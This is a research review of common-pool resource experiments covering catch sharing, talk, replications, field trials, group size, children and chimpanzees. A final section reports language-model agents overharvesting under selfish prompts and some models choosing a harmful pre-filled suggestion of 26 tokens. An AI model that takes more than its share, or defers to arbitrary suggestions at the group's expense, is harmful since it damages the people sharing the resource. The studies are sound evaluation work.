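When members could express disapproval of one another but not impose fines, the threat of disapproval reduced harvesting in mixed groups but not in groups from a single community. In both types of group, however, some fishers criticized others unfairly, and their targets went on to harvest more. De Melo and Piaggio conclude that fishers need to coordinate their disapproval so that it reaches the right people and its meaning is clear.

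### How sharing the catch can protect the pool

Members of a subgroup have less reason to harvest if they must divide their catch equally, because each bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of the resulting catch. Stephan Schott proposed this kind of sharing as a way to protect common-pool resources and tested it in the laboratory with colleagues in 2007. In *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues extended the work to groups that could talk.

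In the investment game, each of 12 players had 28 units of effort. A unit used outside the resource earned 3.25. If the players put a total of X units into harvesting, the resource returned 32.5X − 0.09375X². Without sharing, selfish players would put 24 units each into harvesting, or 288 in total. The social optimum is 156 in total.

Now suppose the players form three groups of four and each group shares its catch equally. A player who adds a unit of effort gives up 3.25 but receives only a quarter of the extra catch. The unit is worthwhile only if it adds at least 13 to the group's catch, as if effort cost four times as much. If a group uses a total of Y units, its members stop adding effort when

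32.5 − 0.09375(X + Y) = 13.

With three equal groups, X is 3Y, so each group uses 52 units and the total is 156, which is the social optimum. Selfish players reach it because each tries to free-ride on their partners' work.

The size of the sharing groups has to suit the resource. In *Shut Up and Fish*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2009) calculated that selfish players would use 238 units in total if they shared in pairs and 92 if they shared in groups of six. At 92 units, they would catch too little and earn about 83 percent of the maximum rent.

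Concern for partners weakens this protection. A player who gives each of the three partners' earnings a weight of g counts (1 + 3g)/4 of the extra catch instead of a quarter. The table shows the effect of this concern with and without sharing.

| Weight on three partners | Total effort, everyone keeps their own catch | Total effort, partners share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 156 |
| 0.2 | 275 | 195 |
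| 0.5 | 258 | 218 |
| 1 | 234 | 234 |

Players who care about their partners hold back when each keeps their own catch, to protect their partners' harvests. They work harder when the group shares its catch, because this increases the common catch at the expense of the other two groups. If players value their partners' earnings as much as their own (a weight of 1), each group acts like one selfish player and sharing makes no difference. A weight of only 0.2 moves a sharing group halfway from the optimum to that outcome.

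### Does talking undo the benefit?

In an experiment with 576 students at McMaster University in Canada, Buckley and colleagues tested 12 combinations of sharing and typed chat. The table shows the main results and the share of the maximum rent that each average level of effort would produce.

| Catch sharing | Who could talk | Average total effort | Share of maximum rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 284 | 32% |
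| None | All 12 players | 263 | 53% |
| Fixed groups of four | Nobody | 150 | 99.9% |
| Fixed groups of four | All 12 players | 165 | 99.7% |
| Fixed groups of four | Sharing partners | 228 | 79% |
| New groups every round | Sharing partners | 187 | 96% |
| New groups every round | Fixed groups other than the sharing groups | 167 | 99.5% |

When participants could not talk, sharing almost halved effort and brought it close to the optimum. Total effort was close to what selfish players would choose both with and without sharing, so most participants seem to have cared little about the earnings of the anonymous people around them.

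When fixed partners could talk to one another, effort rose from 150 to 228, close to the 234 that the theory predicts if each group acts as one player. Talking undid more than half of the reduction in effort from sharing. Sharing was still useful, because these groups harvested significantly less than players who could all talk but did not share.

The rise could mean that talking made partners care about one another, but they could also have agreed to work harder because each expected to gain if the others did the same. Either way, they stopped free-riding on one another, and that free-riding had protected the pool. Letting all 12 players talk weakened the effect of sharing much less, plausibly because any plan to harvest more would then have needed support from people who stood to lose from it.

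Changing partners every round reduced the effect of talk. Effort fell further, from 187 to 167, when students talked with a fixed group but shared with others, although the evidence for this drop is weak. Each condition had only four sessions, and nine of the 12 sessions without talk came from Schott's earlier experiment, so the results without talk mostly don't confirm that experiment independently.

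Partners received equal shares of the catch, but those who put less effort into harvesting kept more of their outside income, so earnings still differed. In *Shut Up and Fish*, Buckley and colleagues found that earnings were most unequal when fixed partners shared and talked, and most equal when students shared with people outside their chat group. Students in the latter arrangement also earned about 17 percent more on average than the fixed partners who talked.

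Buckley and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator keep sharing partners anonymous and change them regularly, though they acknowledge this may not always be feasible. If partners will talk anyway, they suggest using fewer and larger sharing groups. Two groups of six that each acted as one player would use 208 units of effort, compared with 234 for three groups of four. But if members of the six-person groups free-rode instead, effort would fall to 92, so a regulator would need to predict whether partners would cooperate.

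Buckley and colleagues describe Japanese fishers who already pool their catch and bring in more fish per unit of effort than others in the same area who don't. In Tonga, fishers who share informally with changing partners catch more per unit of effort than those who share within fixed groups. Both comparisons fit the theory, but the communities may differ in other ways. Fishers who pool their catch may also find more fish by telling one another where to look, which would raise the catch per unit of effort even if nobody worked less.

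## Do the results hold in other laboratories and in the field?

An independent laboratory has repeated one common-pool experiment, on unequal access to water, and found stronger results than the original. That experiment was not about the effects of group size, identity or concern for others. The evidence that those three effects hold more widely comes from different games, different players and real forests, where causes are harder to establish.

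Researchers use "replication" for several kinds of test. Repeating a game with similar players tests whether the original result was luck. Changing the payoffs tests whether the result depends on the details of the game, and recruiting fishers instead of students tests whether it depends on who plays. When a study changes several of these at once and gets a different result, researchers cannot tell which change was responsible. Colombian fishers might harvest less than American students because they are more restrained, or because restraint reduces earnings less in their version of the game.

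### Repeating an irrigation game

Janssen, Anderies and Joshi (2011), in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, modelled farmers who share a canal. Players first decided how much to invest in the canal, which determined how much water there was. They then harvested the water, and those nearest the source, the head-enders, got first access. A head-ender could take nearly everything, but the tail-enders at the far end would then have little reason to keep investing. Players could discuss the problem freely.

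Investment and joint earnings rose to high levels. Head-enders left water for the others, and tail-enders responded by investing. However, the experiment had only six groups of five, which gives about six independent observations.

Jarke-Neuert (2025), in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, repeated the experiment in another laboratory with more statistical power. The study was double-blind, and Jarke-Neuert registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. All the key results reappeared, with larger effects than in the original, which is reassuring because replications often find smaller ones.

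The replication is stronger evidence of how players behave than of why. Jarke-Neuert describes the head-enders as behaving fairly, but a selfish head-ender might also leave water for the others to keep them investing. An experimenter could separate these motives by looking at how much head-enders take in the last round, when future investment no longer matters.

Villagers in rural Colombia and Thailand also responded to how others shared the water in a similar experiment (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012, *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*). When some players got much more than others in one round, the group contributed less in later rounds. The tail-enders' willingness to reward fair treatment is therefore not limited to university students.

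### Harvesting and contributing with equal payoffs

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from public goods games, so it matters whether people behave similarly when they harvest. Kingsley (2015), in *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*, compared the two tasks using 128 students in fixed groups of four. Each student had 50 tokens per round for 15 rounds and divided them between a private account and a group account. If the group put in X tokens in total, the group account returned

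6X − 0.025X².

In the public goods version, the four students split this return equally. In the common-pool version, each received a share proportional to the tokens they had put in, as in the investment game. In both versions, the group would do best if each student put in 25 tokens, with earnings of 112.5 per round. Selfish students would put in too little in the public goods game (10 tokens each) and too much in the common-pool game (40 tokens each), earning 90 per round in either.

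Kingsley scored cooperation on a scale where selfish play scores 20 and the social optimum scores 50. In some groups, students could also pay 1 unit to fine another member 3 units, after seeing a list of what everyone had put in. The list was in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation.

| Game | Fines possible | Average tokens in group account | Cooperation score | Earnings before fines | Earnings after fines |
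|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | No | 17.2 | 34.4 | $20.64 | – |
| Common-pool | No | 33.2 | 33.6 | $20.54 | – |
| Public goods | Yes | 20.8 | 41.5 | $21.19 | $19.01 |
| Common-pool | Yes | 29.5 | 41.0 | $21.08 | $17.25 |

Students in both games went a little under half the way from selfish play to the optimum without fines, and about 70 percent of the way with them. Kingsley concludes that groups have the same capacity for cooperation in both games. The averages are very close, but with only eight groups per condition, the experiment could reliably have detected only a gap of at least about six points, nearly as large as the effect of the fines.

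Fines made both kinds of group poorer. In the common-pool game, they raised what students earned from their token choices by 54 cents over the session, but cost each student $3.83 on average. There had been little left to gain, because if every student had put in the average of 33.2 tokens, the group would already have earned 89 percent of the maximum rent.

Harvesters may also have lost more to fines than contributors did. Kingsley reports no significant difference in final earnings between the two games, but gives the same p-value (0.916) as for the groups without fines. Calculated from the averages and standard deviations, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which would usually count as significant.

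Kingsley presents the study as a replication of work by Cason and Gangadharan, who had also found that fines increased cooperation in both games without raising earnings. Their two games had different payoffs, so they could not directly compare how much people cooperated in each. With eight groups per condition, Kingsley had only a 15 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as theirs in the public goods game and a 35 percent chance in the common-pool game. Both effects were significant, so fines probably had a stronger effect under Kingsley's payoffs, although luck could have played a part. Because the payoffs, endowments and number of rounds all changed, the study is better evidence that the effect extends to another game than that the original measurements were right.

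### A common-pool game in eleven French cities

Most experiments described so far had a few hundred players at most, many of them students. In *Management of common pool resources in a nation-wide experiment*, Tisserand, Hopfensitz and colleagues (2022) ran a one-round common-pool game with 2,813 people in eleven cities at the same time. They varied group size, how fast the resource recovered, what players knew, and whether the resource was local or national.

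People took significantly less from a local resource than from a national one. This fits localized prosociality, since damage to a local resource falls on people nearby. But players may also have expected their neighbours to show more restraint, or found the consequences easier to imagine. Because the game had only one round, the hope that others would cooperate later cannot explain the difference.

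Recommending a sustainable amount also helped the resource last. People may feel they should follow such a recommendation, or it may simply save them from calculating the amount themselves. Tisserand and colleagues emphasize these two effects, along with differences by age and sex, rather than the effect of group size. The experiment was also used to popularize science, so it may have attracted people unusually interested in the subject.

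### Guarding forests in groups of one to sixteen

Group size varies much more in real commons, but users usually have some influence over it. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) found an exception in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, home to about 4,900 people. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to guard the forest against illegal logging. Officials assigned each parcel to a group of between one and 16 households, who could not choose their parcel or partners. If inspectors found illegal logging that a group had not reported, every household in the group lost part of its payment.

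Households spent the most time on guarding in groups of eight or nine, at about 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover also grew most in parcels shared by nine households, increasing by 15.8 percent between 2001 and 2007. The fitted curve implies growth of about 9 percent with one household, 13 percent with four and 11 percent with 16.

The evidence for a peak is stronger for guarding than for forest cover, where the curve only just reaches statistical significance. The researchers also fitted a curve that has to be symmetrical, so the predicted decline in the largest groups depends partly on the data from smaller ones. Even so, the pattern in forest cover remained when they left out the two parcels with 15 and 16 households, or the parcels guarded by one household.

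Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Households in larger groups were more likely to do no guarding, but larger groups were also more likely to punish members who shirked, which reduced free-riding. Their estimates imply that the extra enforcement offset a little over a third of the increase in free-riding. However, this fraction is the same at every group size in their analysis, so it cannot explain why effort first rises and then falls. To produce that pattern, the balance between the two effects would have to change as groups grow, which Yang and colleagues suggest but do not measure.

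Guarding a forest also differs from harvesting less of it. A household that patrols contributes to a public good, because its partners keep their payments whether or not they patrol. The Wolong results therefore reflect both a public goods problem among the guards and a common-pool problem among everyone who might cut trees.

### Six centuries of Alpine commons

In the Italian Alps, villages that shared forests and pastures seem to have kept their groups from growing too large. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, studied hundreds of these communities in Trentino over about six centuries. Trentino's population grew from about 83,000 in 1312 to 229,000 in 1810, but the average number of people sharing a commons hardly changed.

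Nobody took a regular census of these groups, so Casari and Tagliapietra estimated their size from village charters. They counted the household heads who attended an assembly, adjusted for those who were probably absent, and multiplied by an average household size of 4.5. For example, if 30 heads attended and the charter gave no other information, they would estimate 35 households and 158 people.

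Groups tended to grow if they had fewer than about 150 people and shrink if they had more. Among communities with repeated records, 73 percent of the smallest stayed the same size or grew, compared with 34 percent of the largest. This pattern suggests a natural limit on group size, though errors in the estimates could produce a similar one. If snow kept half a village away from one assembly, the village would look small that year and appear to grow by the next, even if nobody had joined.

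Records of communities that split are better evidence than estimates, because a split is an actual event. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes how communities that had grown too large split into two or more independent ones.

Casari and Tagliapietra offer a simple model of when this makes sense. Suppose running a commons has a fixed cost F, such as holding assemblies and paying a guard, plus a cost of n² for settling disputes and reaching decisions among n people. One large group pays F + n². Two groups of half the size pay 2F + 2(n/2)², or 2F + n²/2. Splitting is therefore cheaper when

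n² > 2F.

With a fixed cost of 20,000, a group would split into two groups of about 100 once it had more than 200 people. The model assumes that organized groups of any size manage the land equally well, so the splits in it result from the cost of organizing people, not from overharvesting.

Communities rich in forest did not differ significantly in size from those rich in pasture. Casari and Tagliapietra therefore think social limits mattered more than ecological ones, either because people can keep track of only a limited number of others or because large assemblies struggle to reach decisions.

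A group of 150 people is about 33 households, nearly four times the best size in Wolong. But the Wolong study measured how well groups of different sizes performed, while the Alpine study measured which sizes lasted. Alpine villagers also shared the use of their land and wrote rules for it, whereas officials had given the Wolong households a specific job.

### Why correlations with group size can mislead

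The Alpine communities show why comparing the condition of fisheries or forests that have different numbers of users can mislead. If groups split when they start to have trouble, the large groups that remain are the ones that cope unusually well. A researcher might then find no link between size and overuse, even though adding people to any given group would harm it.

The condition of a resource can also affect how many people use it. Boats leave depleted fishing grounds for rich ones, so the healthiest fisheries may have the most users. Comparing only commons that still exist makes large groups look even less harmful, because it leaves out those that collapsed under too many users.

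Groups of different sizes also tend to differ in other ways. Officials in Wolong gave larger groups the more distant parcels and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues found that distance and payment each had a roughly linear relationship with guarding effort, which would not produce a peak at intermediate group sizes. Those two factors are therefore unlikely to explain the peak, but a difference that nobody recorded still could. Yang and colleagues knew of no field experiment in this area that had assigned groups at random.

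Even a study that avoided all these problems could miss a curved relationship. In Wolong, the predicted growth in forest cover peaks at nine households per group and is the same for groups of two and groups of 16. A researcher who looked only at groups of two to eight would conclude that larger groups do better, while one who looked only at groups of ten to 16 would conclude that they do worse. A straight line fitted to the whole range could be almost flat. The results of field studies may therefore differ partly because the studies cover different ranges of group size.

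### Community monitoring in six countries

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which communities receive a new programme. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues coordinated six such trials, reported in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Outside organizations helped communities to monitor a shared resource for about a year. In most trials, local people were trained and paid to inspect the resource, then reported their findings to their neighbours.

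| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

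Slough and colleagues combined the six trials and found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's knowledge and satisfaction. According to Purohit's summary in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring did not consistently change people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

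In five of the trials, at least 80 percent of the communities did some monitoring in every quarter of the year, but far fewer did so in Brazil. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low uptake to some communities' difficulty coordinating. Groups that already struggle to act together may therefore be the least likely to adopt monitoring, even though it is meant to help them do so.

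The Ugandan trial suggests that the effects could be small. In Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, six paid villagers in each monitored community measured forest use along set paths every month and presented the results at a meeting. The programme clearly reached people, since 74 percent of households in these villages said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 percent elsewhere. But its effect on overall forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

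Satellite images suggest that some of the cutting moved to less closely watched forest nearby. Within the monitored area, villages with the programme lost half as large a share of forest as villages without it, a saving of about 450 square metres per village, although the evidence for this is weak. In the less closely watched forest, villages with the programme lost an extra 12,600 square metres each, about 28 times the area saved. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who feared being caught cut trees elsewhere.

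Something similar happened in Janssen's token-harvesting experiment, where players with a limited view took isolated tokens when nobody could see them. But in most laboratory games, players have no second, unwatched pool to move to. An experiment in which visible harvests reduce overuse may therefore exaggerate how much a real monitoring programme would reduce it.

Better organization does not always improve the resource either. In *Cooperation in the Commons: Community-based Rangeland Management in Namibia*, Coppock, Crowley and colleagues (2021) found that a programme improved how communities managed their grazing land, but not the health of the land or the welfare of households. They attribute this partly to the land responding little to better management. In the investment game, restraint raises the group's earnings in the same round, whereas people on dry grazing land may have to hold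 back for years before they benefit, if they ever do.

The six trials tested a package of training, payment, inspection and public reports. They did not vary group size or whether people could identify one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of either.

### Which experiments has anyone repeated?

Paul Ferraro, who worked on the six-country trials, says in Newswise's *Community involvement in natural resource management leads to less overexploitation* that scientists gain more from being the first to report a result than from testing it again in a new setting. To try to change this, several teams in the trials asked the same question in the same way and worked under limits on how they could analyse their results.

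No study described here directly repeats an earlier common-pool experiment on group size. Allison and Messick's comparison of three and six harvesters comes closest, because Messick and McClelland had compared the same group sizes two years earlier. But Messick worked on both studies, so the second was not independent. Jarke-Neuert's study is a replication, but its main results concern players' positions along the canal rather than group size.

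Bonfrisco and colleagues' two-player game is the only common-pool experiment described here that tests identity disclosure, and none of the other studies repeats it. The original was small, so a replication with a better design would be fairly cheap.

The studies agree more about prosocial preferences, but none of those described here is a direct replication. Three studies found that proself people harvest more than prosocial people, and Fehr and Leibbrandt found that more cooperative fishers put less pressure on a real fishery. These studies tested similar ideas with different methods. Velez and colleagues got similar results with the same game in three Colombian regions, but one team ran all the sessions and did not measure concern for others separately.

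## Do children, chimpanzees and language models behave the same way?

Children, chimpanzees and language models can all preserve a shared resource, but under different conditions. Pairs of six-year-olds did best when they agreed on rules and took equal shares, while pairs of chimpanzees tended to do best when one animal took most of the food. Language models harvest lightly or heavily depending on the wording of their instructions. Some experiments test group size and one tests visibility, but none compares known partners with anonymous ones.

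### Six-year-olds sharing a water tank

In *An investigation of children's strategies for overcoming the tragedy of the commons*, Koomen and Herrmann (2018) gave pairs of children in Leipzig a tank that a pump slowly filled with water. Each child could open a tap to draw water into a set of tubes, where it floated toy eggs to the top. Each egg earned the child a sweet. A fully open tap drained the tank faster than the pump filled it, and if the water fell to a red line, a plug opened and the rest drained away. A pair that drained the tank at once got about one egg, while a pair that let the water build up could get six or seven.

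Of the 29 pairs that shared a tank, 11 (38 percent) collected the maximum in at least one of three rounds. But in 64 percent of all rounds, the pair got at most two eggs. Another 25 pairs sat side by side with a tank each, and 21 of them succeeded. Like Messick and McClelland's comparison of lone harvesters with groups, this comparison shows the effect of having to share at all. Children with their own tanks also had twice as much water each, so they could draw more freely without causing a collapse.

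Pairs that shared a tank did better in rounds where they split the eggs more equally and where they discussed rules that applied to both of them. About half of the pairs whose conversations the researchers analysed proposed such a rule and then accepted or rejected it. Most of these proposals were for both children to wait, or to take the same amount at the same time, and about a quarter were for taking turns. Success was also more common when the children talked about other things, probably because it made the wait easier. Some children sang or counted aloud together.

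These links don't show that equal shares or rules caused success. A pair whose tank collapsed after one egg could not split it equally and had little time to agree on a rule. A more direct test would let only some pairs talk. The children improved over the three rounds, whereas adults who cannot talk usually don't.

### Waiting in public and in private

*Private and Public Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (Houser, Montinari and Piovesan, 2012) tested the effects of visibility and group size in a study of 406 children aged 6 to 11 in Italy. Of these, 277 children in 16 school classes played the game, while others guessed what the players would do. Each player began with five bracelets. If the whole class waited in silence for ten minutes, everyone received five more. If a child raised a hand to stop the game, that child received the extra five and the others got nothing more.

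In some classes, children could stop the game only by raising a hand. In the others, they could also stop it secretly by marking a sheet of paper during two 30-second windows, after 3 and 6.5 minutes.

If everyone else waited, a child who stopped earned no more bracelets than one who waited. A selfish child therefore had only two reasons to stop: to avoid the wait or to act before someone else did. The second reason is stronger in a large class because more people could spoil the outcome, as in the request game.

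Classes of older children lasted 458 seconds on average when all decisions were public and 338 when children could stop in private. Classes of younger children lasted 240 seconds when all decisions were public and 264 when children could stop in private. Houser and colleagues suggest that only the older children felt ashamed to look selfish. But with so few classes, the difference between public and private decisions was not significant at either age, and none of the regressions tests whether the difference depends on age.

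There is better evidence that children preferred to stop in secret. In the classes with private windows, every child who stopped the game used one, although they could have raised a hand earlier.

Group size mattered more when children could stop in private. In one regression, each additional classmate raised the odds that a child in those classes would stop by roughly 58 percent. Houser and colleagues also conclude that larger groups improved self-control when decisions were public, but the regressions that separate the two conditions show no significant effect of group size on public decisions.

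The public and private results are also hard to compare. In public, the first raised hand ended the game, so other children who were about to stop never got the chance. Several children could stop in the same private window, so private classes would record more stoppers even if children were equally tempted in both conditions. The researchers also used existing classes of 12 to 25 children, so children in large and small classes may have differed in other ways.

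### Chimpanzees in pairs

Koomen and Herrmann gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a similar problem in *Chimpanzees overcome the tragedy of the commons with dominance* (2018). In the first of two experiments, a bottle slowly dripped mango juice into a tube, and two animals in neighbouring enclosures could drink from it. If they drank too fast, the juice drained away. Only three of 18 chimpanzees learned to drink slowly enough on their own, so the experiment used only those three, in every possible pairing.

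A supply shared by the two animals lasted 6 minutes 38 seconds on average, whereas the first collapse came after 14 minutes 6 seconds when each animal had its own. Shared supplies tended to last longer when one animal drank much more than the other, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.067).

Unequal sharing might help because the animal that drinks more needs less self-control. A chimpanzee drinking alone had to slow to about half its preferred rate to avoid a collapse, while two drinking equal amounts each had to slow to about a quarter. In the longest sessions, one animal did tend to leave the drinking area or drink very little.

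The second experiment had 16 chimpanzees in eight pairs. Four pieces of carrot fell within their reach every ten seconds, up to a total of 160. At any time, either animal could grab a rod with eight pieces on it, but then all later carrots fell out of reach. The shared supply lasted 1 minute 44 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 49 seconds for separate supplies. With practice, the animals waited longer when they had separate supplies but grabbed the rod sooner when they shared. The children had improved with practice even when they shared.

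Pairs that had been less willing to feed side by side in an earlier test preserved the carrots for longer. Koomen and Herrmann suggest that the lower-ranking animal in these pairs was afraid to take the rod, so only one animal had to resist it. The data on which animal grabbed the rod trend in the same direction but are not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, a prosocial weight would be the wrong way to describe the lower-ranking animal's restraint, because it came from fear of its partner.

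Chimpanzees and children also differed in a task that was not a common-pool game. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, one chimpanzee tended to keep the resource to itself, while children took turns. The children came from a Western country, but the paper cites similar behaviour in two Kenyan cultures. There, one child usually monopolized the resource in the first round, and in half of the pairs the other child had it in the second.

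### Two chimpanzees or four

The sanctuary experiments compared sharing with not sharing, but never with more than two animals at a time. In *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026) directly tested the effect of group size at Leipzig Zoo. They formed 17 pairs and seven groups of four from 15 chimpanzees and ran 708 trials.

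The animals ate yoghurt by dipping sticks into a bowl. The same sticks, one for each animal, held up the bowl's lid, and a single stick was enough to keep it open. If the animals removed every stick, the lid closed within ten seconds unless one of them put a stick back. Nobody could eat once it had closed.

The lid stayed open for 168 seconds on average in groups of four and 70 seconds in pairs. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, that groups of four would lose the yoghurt sooner. In some experiments with human adults, larger groups did slightly worse than smaller ones.

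The number of sticks could explain part of this result. Suppose the animals ignored the lid and removed each stick at a random time. Removing the last of four sticks would then take 39 percent longer on average than removing the last of two, because

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 1.39.

To check for this, Sutherland and colleagues also ran trials without a lid, in which the animals lost nothing by taking every stick. The table shows how long the animals took, on average, to remove the last stick.

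| Group | Without a lid | With a lid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 44 seconds | 56 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Groups of four | 82 seconds | 165 seconds | 83 seconds |

Even without a lid, groups of four took 38 seconds longer than pairs (1.9 times as long), so some of their advantage did not come from saving the yoghurt. With a lid, they took 109 seconds longer (2.9 times as long), so the extra sticks alone are unlikely to explain the whole result. In pairs, the lid made so little difference that it could have been chance.

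But the control trials don't remove another advantage of the larger groups, which needed only one animal in four to leave its stick in place, while pairs needed one in two. If 30 percent of chimpanzees were willing to wait, 51 percent of pairs would include at least one, compared with 76 percent of groups of four. Sutherland and colleagues objected to this explanation because pairs with especially patient members still did worse than the best groups of four. However, that comparison favours the larger groups because it includes only the best of them.

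Crowding may also have helped. The bowl was the same size in every trial, so it was easier for three animals to keep a fourth away. Crowding would also slow stick removal when there was no lid, but it could matter more when there was one, because the excluded animal's stick then kept the bowl open.

In most human harvesting games, larger groups have to hold back more in total, but here four chimpanzees had to hold back no more than a pair. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect of group size depends on the task, but weak evidence that chimpanzees cooperate better in larger groups. The groups would be easier to compare if the lid for four chimpanzees stayed open only while at least two sticks remained.

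Some of the findings about rank also differ from those in Uganda. Groups of four tended to last longer when their members spent more time near one another in daily life, and when the highest-ranking animal used the sticks for a smaller share of the time. Neither pattern was clear in pairs. The evidence for both patterns is moderate, and the researchers looked for the second only after seeing other results. One team measured tolerance by how close the animals stayed to each other, and the other by how they shared food in a test.

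The 24 groups provide less independent evidence than 24 groups of different animals would, because the same 15 animals appeared in different combinations. The time before the lid closed is also not the same as the amount eaten. A bowl could stay open for a long time because one animal never got to use its stick.

### Language models in groups of up to 256

GovSim, a simulation introduced in 2024, was an early test of how sustainably language models manage a shared resource. Curvo and colleagues repeated and extended it in other languages in 2025. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups in three games, including a common-pool game.

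Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and turn them into computer code. The prompt asked for either a collective strategy, described with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a selfish one. The code played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. Each player saw how many others had held back in the previous round but not who they were. The study therefore tests both group size and concern for others, although that concern comes from the prompt.

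In the common-pool game, each agent could take either its full equal share of the stock or half of it. The stock fully regrew by the next round if everyone took half a share, but nothing was left if everyone took a full one. The table shows how often each model's strategies took the smaller amount, averaged over every possible sequence of choices by three other players.

| Model | Collective prompt | Selfish prompt |
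|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |

Both the prompt and the model made a large difference. Gemini's collective strategies held back only slightly more often than Claude's selfish ones. When every agent had a collective strategy, Claude and GPT did well in groups of every size. Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it achieved only about half of the possible improvement over the worst outcome.

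Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and prompt. After several games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy someone who had earned more. The researchers scored group earnings from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best). After 2,000 generations, the common-pool game score was 91 percent with groups of four and 15 percent with groups of 64. With groups of four, 56 percent of users had collective prompts, compared with 19 percent with groups of 64. Larger groups also did much worse in the public goods game, scoring 4 percent compared with 65 percent for smaller groups.

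The payoffs help explain the difference. If one agent takes a full share while all the others hold back, it doubles its own catch for that round. This lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four but by less than 1 percent in a group of 64, so a selfish agent has less reason to hold back in the larger group.

The makeup of small groups also varies more by chance. Under the game's equations, the stock shrinks toward zero unless more than two thirds of the agents hold back. If half of all agents always hold back and the rest never do, about 31 percent of randomly formed groups of four will exceed that threshold, compared with less than 1 percent of groups of 64. Agents in the small groups that exceed it earn more, and others copy them.

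The decline in large groups is therefore close to what theory predicts for selfish harvesters, and doesn't show that models care less about others when there are more of them. The simulation also assumes that people copy whatever earns the most, and its exact results depend on how strongly they do so. Larger groups remained riskier, however, when Willis and colleagues changed this assumption. The three models are small versions that the researchers ran with little reasoning to save money, and a stronger model might write different strategies.

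### Can tests of a model's preferences predict its harvests?

How people divide points with a stranger helps predict how much they harvest. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar link in language models. They prompted the models with 24 sets of priorities, such as caring about the environment or about other people's earnings. The models then took 15 standard tests of preferences and played a public goods game, a common-pool game and a game about preventing a shared disaster.

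The preferences researchers inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. A model's behaviour in one game predicted its behaviour in another better than those preferences did. The prompts shifted the models' priorities in broadly the intended direction, but how much varied by model and game. A developer who wants to know whether a model will overharvest should therefore test it in a harvesting game rather than rely on a questionnaire.

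Abels and colleagues also separate what a model favours from how well it plans ahead, since either selfishness or short-sightedness can lead to overharvesting.

### How one sentence can change a harvest

An irrelevant suggestion can also change how much a model takes. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) gave seven models a one-round common-pool game for groups of four. Each model chose how many tokens to take, from 0 to 30. The payoffs worked as in the investment game, and a group that took X tokens in total shared a return of 2.3X − 0.025X². The group did best if each member took 11.5 tokens, and the selfish equilibrium was 18.4 each.

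In most trials, the prompt already had a number filled in, followed by a sentence telling the model it could choose another. One of these numbers was 26, which no strategic reasoning supports. If all four players took 26 tokens, the group would lose about 31 units. The table shows, for each of six models, the probability of choosing 26, depending on how the sentence described that number.

| Model | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Shown by default" | "The system suggests" |
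|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |

With the "shown by default" wording, the model was also told to select whatever number it preferred. This wording had the weakest effect, raising the probability of the suggested number by an average of 42 percentage points across all the numbers tested. The "pre-filled" and "system suggests" wordings each raised it by 70 points. The permission to choose freely weakened the effect of both helpful and harmful suggestions.

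Llama almost never chose 26, but when the suggested number was 18, it chose that number at least 99 percent of the time under three of the wordings and never under the permissive one. A test with a single prompt could therefore make the model look either independent or easily led.

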